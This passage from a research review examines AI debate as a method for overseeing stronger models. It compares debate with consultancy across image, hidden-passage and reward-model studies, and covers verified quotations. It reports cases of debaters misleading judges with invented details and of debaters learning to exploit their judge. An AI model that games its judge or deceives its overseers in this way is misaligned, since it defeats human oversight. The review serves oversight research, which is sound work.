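Debates between models that defend only their own beliefs also leave out every mistake the models share. MME allows a rough estimate of how many there are, because its questions are yes-or-no, so exactly one model is right when two disagree. A pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions, so on average each model was wrong in a dispute on about 14% of all questions. The models' average error rate was about 25%, which leaves about 11% of questions on which both must have given the same wrong answer. More than two-fifths of a typical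 model's errors were therefore never debated.

### What a text-only judge can notice

The judge can recognise when a debater contradicts itself. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether an image shows fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan, but concluded that there were fewer cars. Its description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge rejected the argument, partly because it didn't match the description, and chose the other answer.

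Sometimes both debaters contradict themselves, so the contradictions favour neither side. Another debate was about a map of hospital beds in the United States, on which darker states had more beds. The first debater claimed that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, then claimed the opposite in the second round. Its opponent switched the other way. A judge can tell that both are unreliable, but would need to see the map to know which state is darker.

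In debates, models won roughly in proportion to how often they were right. In consultancy, all except Qwen convinced the judge much more often than they were right. This suggests that an opponent makes it harder to win with a bad answer. But Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can still mislead the judge.

What the judge learned in training may also explain part of the result. It was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, much larger than the debaters. One MMMU question is how many molecules of saccharin someone could make from given numbers of atoms. A model that has learned saccharin's formula can work this out without the picture. The paper doesn't report how well the judge did with only the question, or with the two descriptions and no debate, so it's hard to tell how much the arguing contributed.

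Adhikari and Lapata then used the judge's verdicts as training data. A language model rewrote each verdict as an explanation, as if written by someone who could see the image, and two vision-language models learned to produce such explanations. Each test used a dataset not used in training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy verdicts | Trained on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
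| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Some of the improvement could come from learning to reason before answering, because a stronger reasoning model wrote the explanations. However, the same model wrote the explanations from consultancy, which helped less, so the quality of the verdicts probably matters too. Nobody checked the visual details in the explanations against the images, so training could teach a model to repeat false details.

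### Debates about hidden passages

Researchers have studied debate more thoroughly with text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. Unlike the image debaters, they had to defend assigned answers. One always defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

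The debaters could quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer. In consultancy, one model argued for the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
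| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 48% with no help, 76% with debate and 93% with the whole story, so debate closed about 62% of the gap. These figures come from only 47 questions, but debate also closed about 60% of the gap on a larger set of 400. The human judges came close to the 89% that earlier annotators scored with the text, although Khan, Hughes and colleagues expected that figure to be higher on the questions they selected.

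They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model preferred. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging for debate, since rewarding models for winning will make them more persuasive. It also suggests that a single persuasive model is a poor source of evidence about its own answer.

Earlier experiments were less successful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also hid the story from the judge and had debaters quote from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. The later success may therefore depend on how capable the debaters are.

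Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, and a tool verified their quotations. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. But every judge did best when given the article.

In five text tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat answering directly depended on the judge model. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. In the ninth task, the judge saw the same images as the debaters, and its accuracy with debate was not significantly different from its accuracy when answering directly.

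Kenton and colleagues also tested a single consultant arguing for the answer it had chosen, which resembles reading one model's reasoning. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, the judge recognised wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. On the tasks with hidden articles, the judge was more accurate overall without the opponent. The model chose the right answer on 88% of these questions, so a judge that always agreed would have scored 88% without detecting any mistakes.

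### Why verified quotes matter

A verified quotation gives the judge evidence that neither debater could have invented. Khan, Hughes and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell.

In one test, judges saw only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone, apparently because the debaters' arguments helped the one defending the wrong answer. The tool that verifies quotations is not a complete safeguard, because model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, and the tool can't ensure that a quotation is relevant or in context. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

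The debaters in effect assemble a reference as they argue. Each has a reason to include whatever the other leaves out, so the reference should be thorough on the points that matter to the dispute. The descriptions in the image debates can also cover a disputed detail, but unlike a verified quotation, which is part of the evidence, a description is a debater's own claim about it.

The nearest equivalent for an image would be a crop. A debater could give the coordinates of a region, and a program would cut it from the original so that neither side could alter it. A model that claims there is a metal scale next to the oranges at the market stall would have to mark the scale, and the judge would see only that part of the photograph. The opposing model can't show with one crop that there is no scale, but it doesn't need to if the first model has to show where the scale is. To settle a count, one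 model could mark every orange, and the other could mark any that the first missed or counted twice.

The original debate proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) included something similar. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debaters in some of its experiments revealed information to help a limited judge classify images.

A judge that takes only text can't look at a crop, so it would need a tool that turns the region into words or numbers. Measuring the colour of the bicycle's pixels would be fairly reliable. Reading a sign or naming an object requires another model, which may make the same mistake as the debaters. Verifying a quotation requires no interpretation, because the program only has to compare two strings. The two Molmo models in the image debates can point to places in an image, but a text-only judge can't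 work out from coordinates alone what is there.

The judge could instead be a vision-language model that sees only the disputed regions of the image. The KAIST and Krafton study suggests that such a judge may be better at small visual checks than at grading a whole answer. A crop can mislead by leaving out context, but the other debater could then ask for a wider one.

Source URLs are a weaker form of verification. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters tag their evidence with its source URL. This helps a judge who can open the page, but the URL alone doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

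### Debates in which the judge has no hidden source to recover

People and models may respond differently to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false claim before and after a debate. Each pair of claims was about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges saw the full transcript. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private document to quote from, so the judges had to rely on the arguments and what they already knew.

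Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain why they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final accuracy a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. The improvement is statistically significant, but it is less clear that people ended up better than chance, because the interval includes 50%.

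The results for models were more varied than the title suggests. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. Most of these models could already answer far more of the questions than the people could, so they had less to gain.

Carro and colleagues also put true or false beliefs into the models' instructions to imitate people's prior beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy hardly changed, and with a false belief it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that keeps defending a belief from its instructions may just be following them, which is different from a person refusing to change their mind. The study gives good reason not to assume that model judges will respond to debates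 as people do, but it is weaker evidence that people are better judges in general.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of training rewards. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic argued that it was right or wrong. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. It had access to everything, but the solution was difficult to check. The study compared this judge with one that heard only the proposer's defence.

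The critic improved the judge's labels for three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The other two combinations showed no improvement. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, signs of independent checking appeared in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations.

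A text-only judge in an image debate can't meet the second condition for a visual claim. It can check a debater's arithmetic, but if a critic objects that the bicycle is black, the judge can only decide whom to believe. This is another reason to give it crops or measurements instead of longer arguments.

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the labels were but did not train a model on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in reinforcement learning and found less exploitation of the judge than with ordinary AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues describe another recent study in which debaters learned to exploit their judge, so debate doesn't reliably prevent exploitation.

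### Missing information as a stand-in for weaker ability

Researchers hide a passage or an image from the judge to imitate a supervisor who is less capable than the models being supervised, although lacking information is a different problem from lacking ability. This method is convenient because the researchers know the right answers and can control exactly what the judge lacks.

A judge who hasn't read a story will usually understand the decisive sentence when a debater quotes it, but one who can't follow a difficult proof may still be lost after a debater points to the decisive line. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains with hidden passages come from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it reason. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this, since debate helped most clearly when the judge lacked an article. They argue that experiments should also use judges with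 weaker skills, because future AI systems may surpass people in reasoning as well as knowledge.

The image debates are an especially clear case of a judge lacking information. The judge was larger than the debaters and trained for reasoning, so it may have been the most capable model involved on a mathematics question. Its success therefore doesn't show that a less capable judge could supervise the debaters.

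A judge without the image can also check less than many real supervisors can. A person who can't check a long medical report without help can usually look at part of the scan or ask for an earlier one. Debate might work better for that person than for a judge that can't check any visual claim. So the experiments with text-only judges could make debate look either more or less useful than it would be in practice.

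Researchers could separate the effect of a judge's missing information from the effect of its weaker ability by showing the same saved set of image debates to small and large judges, each with and without the image. Kenton and colleagues' image task covered only one of these cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the judge and had the image in both roles, so the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters.
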